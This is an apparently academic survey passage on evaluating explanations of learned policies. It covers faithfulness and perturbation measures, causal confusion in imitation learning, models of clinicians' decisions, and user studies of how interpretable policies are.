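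Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise even between complete rankings. They construct a score over four binary features that equals 20 when all four are 1. Resetting a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compare three attributions, using the top two features of each for the last two measures:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
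|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but when only its top two features are kept and the other two are removed, almost none of the score remains. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the function's score, so the conflict between the measures doesn't arise from added evidence counting against the score.

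Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete. A list of important features might mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict how the output changes when they do. Evaluators have to decide which of these claims they are testing before they choose a measure. This is convincing for policies, since an engineer planning for a failed sensor needs a different explanation from a passenger. But a test can still be poor when the claim is clear. If the claim is that braking depends on G and C together, removing one feature at a time will still miss it.

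### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies measures of this kind to reinforcement learning. It includes MLP policies for four tasks with tabular states, from Cart Pole with 4 features to a commercial basketball game with 520, and convolutional policies for two Atari games. None of the policies are trees, but one of the seven explanation methods for tabular states, TabularSHAP, fits a boosted tree ensemble to the network's actions and explains that ensemble with TreeSHAP.

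Two measures set features to a reference value such as zero and record how often the policy keeps its action. AIM does this to the features ranked most important, so a low value is good, and AUM does it to the least important, so a high value is good. The other two add a little random noise and record how far the network's output moves. PGI adds it to important features, where a large movement is good, and PGU to unimportant ones. All four average over different numbers of features. These are some of the results for Cart Pole:

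| Method | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |

TabularSHAP is the best of the seven on the first two measures, but sixth and fifth on the others. LIME is the worst on AIM but close to the leaders on PGI. Xiong and colleagues blame these disagreements on the noise measures, which they say lack a solid theory. The measures also test different things. AIM and AUM concern the action, and TabularSHAP explains a copy trained on actions. PGI and PGU concern small movements in the network's output, which gradients describe directly. The noise measures also share the gradient's weakness in flat regions, where small changes leave the score the same regardless of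 the explanation.

The comparison also favors methods that can produce negative attributions. Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by signed attribution and by absolute value, then reported the better result. Two of the seven methods produce only positive numbers, so their two rankings were identical.

On Flappy Bird, where the policy does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, six of the seven methods had a higher AIM than AUM, meaning that resetting the features they ranked as important changed the action less often than resetting the ones they ranked as unimportant. Only TabularSHAP had the expected order. The scores can't show whether the other six methods misranked the features or the reference values produced states in which the network's actions are weak evidence of how it normally plays.

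The same paper describes better evidence from Naraka: Bladepoint, a fighting game. Bots attacked twice before using a skill that experts use after one attack. TabularSHAP gave the most weight to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that set the input wrongly, and after they fixed it, the bots learned the expert combination. The explanation led to a specific claim about the cause, and fixing the error tested that claim.

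### States that cannot occur

A perturbation test is easiest to interpret if the altered states could occur. If only (0,0) and (1,1) occur on the road, resetting C in (1,1) gives (1,0), which never appeared in training. Two clones that drive identically on the road could therefore get opposite test results.

Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that scores can also change with the replacement values and the order of removal. In (1,1), resetting both features to (0,0) lowers the braking score by 1, but replacing them with a random state from the road lowers it by only 0.4 on average. The same explanation has an AOPC of 0.33 with the first replacement and 0.13 with the second, just as Shapley values depend on the background distribution. Akter et al. treat such measures as complementary evidence. *For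 Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* repeats its evaluation with two kinds of replacement, which at least shows whether a result depends on which one is used.

Another remedy is to remove the highly ranked features from all the training data and train a new model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR, a benchmark for image classifiers, does this. But the new model may use whatever information remains. If an engineer deletes C from the braking data and retrains, the new clone can brake when G=1 and be right in 90% of states. That small loss of accuracy shows that G can largely replace C in the data, but the original clone may have relied heavily on C.

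### Changing the game instead of the input

In work on games, researchers usually make saliency maps by blurring or masking part of the screen, which produces images that the game would never draw. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, instead changed the game's state and let it draw the new screen, to test the kind of claim that researchers base on such maps. They found 46 of these claims in 11 papers, of which 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

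Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. They moved the bricks sideways, which leaves a tunnel just as useful. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it depended on where the tunnel was. That doesn't fit an agent that recognises tunnels in general. The saliency maps could still be accurate in every one of these states if the network responds to tunnels only in some places, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the general claim than against the maps.

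In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. Correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but their intensity was a poor guide to how much altering the score would reduce the reward.

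A third experiment moved enemies towards and away from the player to test whether saliency on an enemy means the agent has noticed that the enemy is close. Saliency hardly changed with distance, which is good evidence against that interpretation. The result does not show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, and testing that would require recording its moves.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their agents were convolutional networks that read pixels, so the results don't transfer directly to small MLPs, but the method does, and it is easier to apply when the state is a short list of features. To test the braking clone, an engineer can move the leading car back in a simulator and let the simulator recompute every feature, rather than overwriting G alone, which could make it inconsistent with the other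 features.

### Letting the episode run on

Even with realistic states, the tests so far mostly cover a single decision. If a clone drives on in (0,1), a single-step test records one changed action but not the higher speed at which the car then reaches the short gap.

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, used whole episodes to find out which decisions a policy's return depends on:

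1. Run the policy many times. On first reaching a state, decide at random whether to replace the policy's action there with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and keep to that choice for the rest of the run.
2. Mark each run as a pass or a fail, for example by whether its return exceeds a threshold.
3. Rank a state highly if runs tend to pass when the policy acts there and fail when the default does.
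4. Check the ranking with a new policy that follows the original in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else.

The formulas for step 3 come from software testing, where programmers look for a bug by comparing the lines of code that run in passing tests with those that run in failing tests. The table shows how often the new policy had to use the original policy to recover 90% of the original's return.

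| Task | Steps using the original policy, their ranking | Steps using it, random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 69% |
| Krull | 35% | 98% |
| Pong | 42% | 78% |
| MiniGrid | 76% | 98% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 91% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 92% |

The impressive CartPole result isn't typical. Of the 23 Atari games, 13 needed the original policy in at least 84% of steps, and 6 never recovered 90% of the return. Pouget and colleagues also took the best of four formulas at each point, which gives their ranking an advantage over a single random one. They stress that the default action can often replace the policy in most states. In Breakout, the original policy was needed in only 10% of states, but those states came up so often that they accounted for 54% of steps.

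The method only needs to run a policy, so it would work for a tree as well as for the trained networks in these experiments. Its results depend on the default. If the default in the braking example is to drive on, the decision in (0,1) would rank low because driving on does little harm there. The shortened policy could then become "brake if G=1", the same rule that VIPER's weighting produced.

Low-ranked decisions can also have a large combined effect. Pouget and colleagues compared a CartPole policy that had a return of 200 to one whose training they had stopped early, at a return of 97. The two policies took the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states, so most of the difference between them was in lower-ranked states.

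An engineer could run a similar test on a feature such as closing speed by hiding it from the policy for a whole episode. The return would then reflect both the changed actions and the different states they lead to. The engineer could separate these two effects by recording, at every step, what the policy would have done with the true closing speed.

### Scoring the measures on decision trees

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tried to establish which of the many conflicting measures work. They reasoned that a decision tree's explanation can be read directly from the tree, so a sound measure should give that explanation a perfect score.

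They trained regression trees to predict a number determined by how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. Each dataset had 52,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels, one with black backgrounds and the other with photographs of textures. To explain a prediction, they took the pixels tested on the tree's path and weighted them by impurity. These are the average scores over 2,000 validation images:

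| Measure | Perfect score, according to the study | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

They write in their abstract that the best measure was 30% off the value expected for a perfect explanation, although 0.787 is only 21% below 1. They conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

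That conclusion assumes that the weighted path is a perfect explanation, and the braking trees show that it may not be. In (0,1), Tree A's path includes a redundant test of G, which gets more weight than the test of C because it comes first and has the greater impurity. Resetting G to 0 changes nothing, since it is already 0, while resetting C stops the braking. Faithfulness correlation with single features is therefore −1, the worst possible score. The equivalent Tree B tests only C in this state, and its path scores 1. Here −1 is a fair score for Tree A's path as an account of what the action depends on.

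The trees in the study had no depth limit, and Izza and colleagues found the most redundancy in long paths. Black backgrounds add to the problem because a tree's prediction may depend on a pixel being black, and resetting that pixel can't change the output if the replacement colour is also black.

The expected scores are also doubtful. AOPC is an average drop in the model's output, so its best value depends on the model. For the braking rule in (1,1), the best value is 0.33. Infidelity requires attributions in the same units as the output. Impurity weights are not in those units, so we should expect their infidelity to be large.

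So the study doesn't show how unreliable the measures are, because it mixes their errors with errors in its own standard. The comparison between the two datasets is more informative. The explanation method was the same in both, but faithfulness correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.298 when the backgrounds became textured. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to altered images unlike any in training. This is plausible, though the second tree may also have had more redundant paths. They say all four measures did worse on the textured images, but the region perturbation score rose slightly.

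Other checks don't rely on tree paths. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found AOPC and the faithfulness estimate unreliable in tests of consistency, and that Hedström and colleagues (2023) found none of ten measures perfect. *F-Fidelity* (2024) took sets of explanation methods whose correct ranking was already known and calculated how well each measure reproduced it. This design is better because a measure no longer has to produce a particular number. The paper's own measure, which is meant to tolerate unfamiliar inputs, consistently did better than existing ones on images, time series and text, but the experiments didn't include policies. Ranking methods is also probably easier when the experimenter has built in the differences between them than when two good methods are nearly equal.

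Trees are one kind of model with known reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists linear models and small networks with hand-set weights. In a linear model with weights w, resetting feature i to its baseline bᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the values of the other features. Deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with that baseline then all give the same answer, so an explanation method that gets it wrong is faulty. But linear models have no interactions between features, and interactions caused most of the disagreements above. The hand-set braking network has an interaction, and there is no single correct attribution for (1,1) even though the network's workings are fully known.

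### Randomising the weights

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that deletion measures can reward even explanations that contain no information about the model. For example, the rule "list every feature that equals 1" does not use the network, yet in (1,1) it lists both G and C and gets the highest possible comprehensiveness.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed weight randomisation in 2018 to detect such cases. The engineer replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and explains the same state again. According to *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), an explanation that stays the same doesn't depend on what the model learned. The rule above would still list G and C, so it would fail the test.

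This test needs more than one state. The gradient at (1,1) is zero for both the trained braking network and a random network whose hidden units happen to be off there. The two explanations match, and both are correct. Over many states, the gradients of the two networks would differ.

Weight randomisation can expose a useless method, but other evidence is needed to show that a method is right. For example, a method that computed exact Shapley values and then swapped those of G and C would pass, because its explanations would change with the weights, but it would still credit the wrong features. *Evaluating Explainability* combined weight randomisation with other checks on Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, two methods that draw heat maps for image models. Both would have seemed faithful from the accuracy of the randomised models alone, but the fuller comparison favoured Ablation-CAM.

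A tree has no weights to randomise, so the nearest equivalent test is to shuffle the recorded actions among the states, grow a new tree and check that the explanations change.

### Planting a rule

An experimenter can also write the rule that generates the training data, train a model on that data, and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. In images, the rule might make the label depend on small objects inside a larger one. In text, researchers plant a shortcut, such as a word that always appears with one label. Researchers can use this method to test explanations of ordinary neural networks, including ones that nobody can interpret directly.

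This test can give the wrong result because a model can fit the data without learning the planted rule. For example, the clone trained on a recording without (0,1) learned "brake if G=1", so a faithful explanation of it names only G. The test would count that explanation as wrong and one that names both features as right.

Tests against human judgement have the same problem, but worse, because nobody knows what rule the model should have learned. Akter et al. discuss brain-scan classifiers whose heat maps overlap more with tumours after special training. They argue that this shows only that the maps highlight the right place, since a classifier can reach high accuracy on such data without relying mainly on the tumour.

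With a planted rule, the experimenter can at least check what the model learned before scoring any explanation. The check has to include states where the planted rule and its likely substitutes give different actions, because high accuracy on data like the training sample isn't enough. For this clone, that means running it in (0,1).

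## Whether the explanation describes the model or the demonstrator

The rule "brake if G=1" is a complete and faithful explanation of the clone trained on the recording that lacked (0,1), but it is wrong about the driver. Testing the clone more carefully won't expose the error, because the clone ignores closing speed. An engineer who wants to explain the driver has to ask which other rules also fit the recording, and whether the driver saw anything the recording leaves out.

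### Many policies fit one recording

With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible states. A recording that covers m of them does not determine the action in the rest, so 2^(2ⁿ − m) rules fit it perfectly. With five features and 20 of the 32 states recorded, that is 4,096 rules. The learning algorithm selects one of them through its tie-breaking or its bias toward simple rules, which have nothing to do with the driver.

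In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it would still grasp the cup in every demonstration.

Policies can behave identically and still have different explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy for a task, recorded its action in every state, and trained several networks on that recording with different random seeds. For each network, they then built the full chain of states it could reach, with the probability of each transition. Some networks had the same chain but ranked the features differently by average gradient. This is called the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for equally good models that explain the data differently.

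Part of the difference may come from the measure, because gradients depend on how scores change between states, as the two braking networks showed. But the networks must also have differed in states they didn't normally reach, because combining them made them more robust when the environment changed, which combining identical rules would not have done. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studied the same effect in models that predict driving actions. Gross and colleagues reported that boosted trees and graph neural networks with similar validation performance gave clearly different explanations of the same predictions. An engineer who trains one network and reads its ranking as the expert's priorities may be reporting an effect of the random seed.

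### A clone that brakes because its brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known case of a clone that relies on the wrong cue. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. Its training error is low, but it drives badly. A network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well, even though it has less information. Causal confusion is the failure in which a clone treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

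The braking example can include such a light. Let L=1 if the car braked at the previous step. Suppose the driver still brakes in 60% of steps but changes action in only 2% of them, because braking lasts a while. L then matches the driver's action 98% of the time, while G and C each match it 90% of the time. A tree limited to one test will therefore be "brake if L=1". On the road, this clone will never brake if the light starts off and never stop braking if it starts on.

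The tree's path, "L=1, brake", makes the fault obvious to anyone who knows what turns the light on, but an attribution might not. The table gives Shapley values for braking when a short gap is closing fast and the light is on. The conditional values are calculated with the recorded states as background, assuming that the light is on equally often in every kind of braking state.

| Policy and method | Gap | Closing speed | Light |
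|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake if L=1", marginal | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| "Brake if L=1", conditional | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| "Brake if G=1 or C=1", marginal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Brake if G=1 or C=1", conditional | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The marginal values separate the two policies completely, but the conditional values are nearly the same for both because each of the three features predicts the other two so well. An engineer who saw only the faulty clone's conditional chart would find the gap and closing speed on it and might well be reassured.

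If the engineer switches the light on by hand above an empty road, the clone brakes, which shows that it uses the light. Testing the driver in the same way requires switching the light while the driver is driving. In the recording, the driver brakes in 98% of the steps with the light on. If the light were forced on at random moments, the driver would brake in only 60% of them, which is the driver's usual rate. Causal notation writes these two probabilities as p(brake | L=1) and p(brake | do(L=1)), where "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that observed frequencies don't show how an expert would respond if someone set the state.

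### The original experiments

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the problem by adding the previous action to the inputs of clones for MountainCar, the simulated hopping robot Hopper and three Atari games. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other clones did but scored lower.

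The same pattern appears in an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues. Networks that also received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for networks without that history.

Their remedy trains one network to work with any subset of the features, then searches for the right subset. In one version, the network acts using randomly chosen subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the return. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes within tens of episodes and left out the previous action. In the other version, the expert labels the states where the actions chosen using different subsets disagree most. This needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger on the same two tasks but didn't work on the Atari games.

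Only the version with expert queries tests the demonstrator directly. The version based on return finds the features that make a policy successful, and the expert relies on the same features only if they perform well and have no needless habits. A driver who slows slightly at every bridge for no reason would get a slightly lower return, so the search would drop bridges from the explanation. The search also becomes impractical with many features, because there are too many subsets to try. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), for example, encodes camera images as 153,600 numbers.

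### Whether more data would help

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. In these experiments the previous action is in the data, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every state and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's policy. A larger tree with enough examples of the driver starting and stopping would learn "G or C" and ignore the light. They argue that the clone fails because its data or model is too limited, and that feedback makes this worse because each wrong action changes the next input.

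Both sides agree that the clone uses the brake light, and that more data won't help if the expert reacts to something the recording leaves out. Suppose the driver brakes for pedestrians and no feature records them. The light then shows that the driver reacted to something a moment ago, so even a perfect predictor would use it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in the brake-light case as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

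Letting the clone act during training can help even when the expert has private information. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such training can eventually recover the expert's behaviour, whereas methods that learn only from recordings come to rely on the misleading features.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion among the problems of robot policies that use past observations. Recent experiments mostly support the view that limited data causes it. In *BPP* (2026), Mark, Liang and colleagues had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password, which requires it to remember how many buttons it has pressed. When they also trained the network to predict this number, its predictions improved on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56%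 to 19%. Anyone choosing between the networks by testing a probe only on the expert's recordings would have picked the worse one.

*WorldToken* (2026) shortened the history available to 50 trained robot policies from ten steps to one or two, and all 50 succeeded less often. Policies trained with short histories from the start avoided much of this drop. So a clone can depend heavily on information that the task may not require, and this dependence is poor evidence that the demonstrator needed the information.

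In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls were associated with a white background. The robot learned to rely on the background and succeeded in 44% of trials. One diagnostic method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but wasn't the cause. Another traced them to the demonstrations with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. Because this correction was based on the second explanation, its success is good evidence that the explanation describes the clone.

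In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked demonstrators' eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and trained clones to concentrate their internal activity where the player had looked. Plain cloning scored lower in all 15 games when a symbol on the screen showed the previous action. Training with gaze improved on plain cloning by an average of 27% with the symbol and 13% without it.

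They also present the resulting activity maps as explanations. Training rewards the maps for matching a person's gaze, so they should look sensible whether or not the clone uses those parts of the screen. Gaze is also limited evidence about the player, because people look at things that don't affect their decisions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that distractions can draw an expert's eye. Their method isn't designed for clones that copy past actions over time.

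### Modelling what a doctor believes

Some methods set out to explain the demonstrator from the start. INTERPOLE, by Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, assumes that a doctor holds a belief b, which gives each possible condition of the patient a probability. After action a and result z, the belief becomes

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(z | a, s′),

where T is how the doctor thinks the condition develops and O is how likely the doctor thinks each result is. Every action has a centre μₐ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose centre is nearest:

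π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²).

A larger η makes the choice more predictable. The method estimates all these quantities together from recorded tests and decisions. T and O describe the doctor's assumptions about the disease, which may be wrong.

Suppose a doctor starts undecided and declares a patient healthy after two negative test results. If the doctor thinks a negative result is three times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one, the two results raise the doctor's belief that the patient is healthy from 50% to 90%. If the true ratio is only 1.5, they justify a belief of about 70%. The same decisions therefore fit both a cautious doctor who overrates the test and a less cautious one who understands it. In a simulation of this kind, INTERPOLE recovered the doctor's true threshold for declaring a patient healthy, about 90%, while a method that first estimated the test's real accuracy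 arrived at about 70%.

In the same simulation, a recurrent network predicted when the doctor would stop testing almost as well as INTERPOLE did, with an error of 2.22 compared with INTERPOLE's 2.14. But the network's error in the underlying action probabilities was about 100 times larger than INTERPOLE's. This is strong evidence that matching a demonstrator's behaviour isn't enough to show that a model describes the demonstrator. It is weaker evidence that INTERPOLE would work in hospitals, because the simulated doctor reasoned in exactly the way the method assumes.

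The real data covered 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, and the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Hüyük and colleagues concluded that 6.5% of patients had apparently been diagnosed late and that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. But the model predicts scans too poorly to support judgements about individual doctors. Given one visit with a scan and one without, it assigns the higher probability of a scan to the correct visit only 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

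Hüyük and colleagues consulted nine clinicians. All nine preferred the belief histories to raw records, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a description in terms of rewards. These preferences show that the format is appealing, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, appeal can't establish faithfulness. Hüyük and colleagues say they don't claim that their method identifies anyone's real intentions.

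### Trees that adapt to the patient's history

POETREE, the soft-tree method of Pace and colleagues, maps observations directly to actions. Each leaf outputs an action, a prediction of the patient's next results, and a list of numbers that summarises the history and becomes an input at the next visit. The tree a clinician reads can therefore change from visit to visit.

For the MRI decision, the trees suggest further scans for a patient who is getting worse. They suggest none once severe symptoms and a small hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's, have made dementia certain. This resembles published guidelines, which is useful outside evidence, though doctors may follow a guideline for their own reasons. INTERPOLE explains the same kind of patient differently, partly because its regions couldn't represent the drop in scans after diagnosis.

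Pace and colleagues compared several models and asked five UK clinicians to score how well they could understand each one. The last two columns give the same pairwise measure as above, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Clinicians' score out of 10 | MRI decisions | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | not reported |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
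| Recurrent network with feature importances | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

The clinicians found the tree without history easiest to understand, although it predicted scans hardly better than chance. INTERPOLE did worse here than in its own paper, where it scored 0.60, so the results seem sensitive to how researchers prepare the data or fit the model. Each paper's simulation also favours the method it proposes. Pace and colleagues wrote a treatment rule based on the last three tests, which suits a tree with memory, while Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who updates beliefs, which suits INTERPOLE. Each method recovered the kind of reasoning it was built to find. Nobody knows which kind the doctors in the Alzheimer's study used.

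On 4,222 intensive-care patients, POETREE scored 0.68 for predicting antibiotic prescriptions, about the same as the recurrent network's 0.67. Pace and colleagues also used the MRI trees to flag doctors' unusual decisions. In 8.4% of visits, the model gave at least a 90% probability to a scan that the doctor didn't order. They suggest these decisions may be flaws in care, but the same pattern would appear if the doctor knew something outside the record, such as a patient's refusal.

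### Searching for the features an agent uses

In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) treat the demonstrator's features as unknown. They combine eight simple operations, such as finding the next vehicle ahead or subtracting two speeds, to generate 308 candidate features. They grow a large tree from these features with a modified CART algorithm, then prune it to reduce its size and the number of features it uses.

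They tested this on simulated traffic controlled by two policies they had written themselves. One was a tree with 39 leaves that used six of the 308 features. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can copy exactly. Even the smallest trees they evaluated averaged more than 90% accuracy for both policies. At moderate pruning, providing the six correct features in advance improved accuracy by less than 0.25 percentage points. Accuracy was much lower with a plausible but wrong set of features that described nearby vehicles but not junctions.

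This shows that the search finds features good enough for prediction, but they may not be the right ones, because many of the 308 are probably correlated and could replace one another. Bewley and colleagues wrote the policies, so they could have counted how many of the six true features each tree selected, but they report only accuracy, failures and the number of features used.

### What would support a claim about the demonstrator

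The most direct evidence comes from changing what the demonstrator sees. This is easy when the demonstrator is a network. A human driver can use a simulator in which the brake light comes on at random. Experimenting with patients' care would be unethical, but a doctor can judge two written cases that differ in one test result. These experiments can also test the effect of information missing from the recording, if the experimenter thinks to include it. If a driver's braking changes when pedestrians are removed from the simulator, an explanation that uses only G and C is incomplete.

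New situations are most informative when the candidate explanations predict different actions in them. Of the rules "G or C", "G" and "L", only "G or C" predicts braking when the light is off and a long gap is closing fast. When the light is off and the gap is short but not closing, "G" predicts braking and "L" doesn't. Observing the driver in these two situations is enough to choose between the three rules, whereas thousands of ordinary recorded steps might not be. For the doctor with two negative tests, the most useful question is how confident they are that the patient is healthy, because one explanation predicts an answer of about 90% and the other about 70%.

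Held-out data from the same source provide a much weaker test. Bewley and colleagues' trees generalised well when trained on the largest of five road layouts but poorly when trained on the smallest, which probably had too little variety to reveal the whole policy.

Agreement between different types of model trained on the same data can rule out some chance results. If a tree, a boosted ensemble and an MLP all depend on closing speed, the result is unlikely to come from one algorithm's tie-breaking or one random seed. But, like retrained surrogates, the models are all affected by the same gaps in the recording. If the light matches the action 98% of the time in the training data, small versions of all three might rely on the light, and their agreement would not be evidence that the driver did too.

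## What people can do with an explanation

An engineer can measure how often a tree agrees with a network without anyone reading the tree. Studies with participants test what happens when someone does read it. They mostly use four kinds of task:

| Task | What the participant does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | Works out what the policy will do in a given state | Simulatability |
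| Fault finding | Points out where or why the policy goes wrong | Whether the explanation exposes a fault |
| Agent comparison | Chooses the better of two policies | Whether the participant can judge performance |
| Trust rating | Rates the policy, often from 1 to 5 | The participant's attitude, deserved or not |

An explanation may be enough for someone to predict a policy's actions but not to recognise its faults or compare it with another policy. A passenger who knows that the faulty clone brakes only when the gap is short can predict every action it takes. To recognise the fault, the passenger must also know that a car should brake when a long gap is closing fast. Comparing the clone with a correct driver also requires knowing how serious that mistake is.

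Engineers can test a diagnosis by fixing the suspected cause of a fault and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the bots in Naraka: Bladepoint. A trust rating has no such outside check unless the researcher compares it with how well the policy performs, which matters because high trust is a bad result if, for example, the policy drives a car that crashes.

### Size and computation time as stand-ins

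Studies with participants are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used measures of simulatability that a computer can calculate. They followed Zachary Lipton's 2018 distinction between working out a single action and reading the whole policy, and measured the time a processor takes to compute an action and the size of the policy in bytes.

Both numbers depend on how the policy is programmed. A software library can hide the size of a large network by computing it as one fast matrix operation. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" the policies into plain Python, with every calculation written out in sequence. A linear policy for MountainCar becomes three weighted sums, such as 0.969 × position − 30.83 × velocity + 0.575, followed by comparisons to find the largest.

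They applied this to linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees, and small MLPs. Of the roughly 40,000 policies they had distilled from neural experts, about 35,000 were for classic control tasks. They recruited no participants, and instead checked the two measures against earlier evidence:

- An earlier study had found that people judge trees of different sizes differently. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements whatever their size. Unfolding separated them.
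- Other user studies had found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. Computation time also favours trees over MLPs.
- Proofs about larger MLPs should take much longer. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per task, each asking whether any state in a certain range leads to an action in a certain range. Among queries where the answer was no, verification time rose exponentially with both measures.

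The third check covered only MLPs, because trees need different verification software, so it can't confirm how the types rank. The user studies behind the second check were about classifiers, not policies.

The ranking changes when policies are compared by size instead of computation time, and an MLP can then rank above a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's view of compact networks, but Lipton argued for that view without testing it with participants.

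The two measures can conflict. Suppose a policy brakes when at least three of five warnings are on. Any tree for this rule has at least 20 leaves, although a reader reaches an action after three to five tests. A linear policy that counts the active warnings and compares the total with three fits on one line, but the reader needs all five values for every action.

In this case most people would probably find the linear policy easier for both purposes, because it only requires counting to five. If the weights were numbers such as −30.83, they would probably prefer the tree. A processor adds both kinds of number in about the same time, so computation time doesn't reflect how much harder the second kind is for a person. Neither measure accounts for whether the reader knows what the features mean.

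Kohler and colleagues also compared the measures with return. By both measures, the best compromise was an MLP on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. On Seaquest, which has 180 features, none of the small policies reached the target score. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of both measures, with 81% of total importance for computation time and 36% for size. The measures seem useful for screening thousands of policies, but people would still need to read the policies when a tree and an MLP rank closely.

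### Tracing a tree by hand

Qian and colleagues tested simulatability directly with 50 participants, using the decision tree they had fitted to a PPO network playing MsPacman. Participants saw four game states, worked out the tree's action in each, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also timed each answer.

Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings in the appendix, but they give no accuracy rate, average time or average rating in the text. They conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. To show that it preserves trust, they would need to compare the tree with the original network. Their methods section describes such a comparison, using paired gameplay clips, but their account of the study mentions only the rating of the tree.

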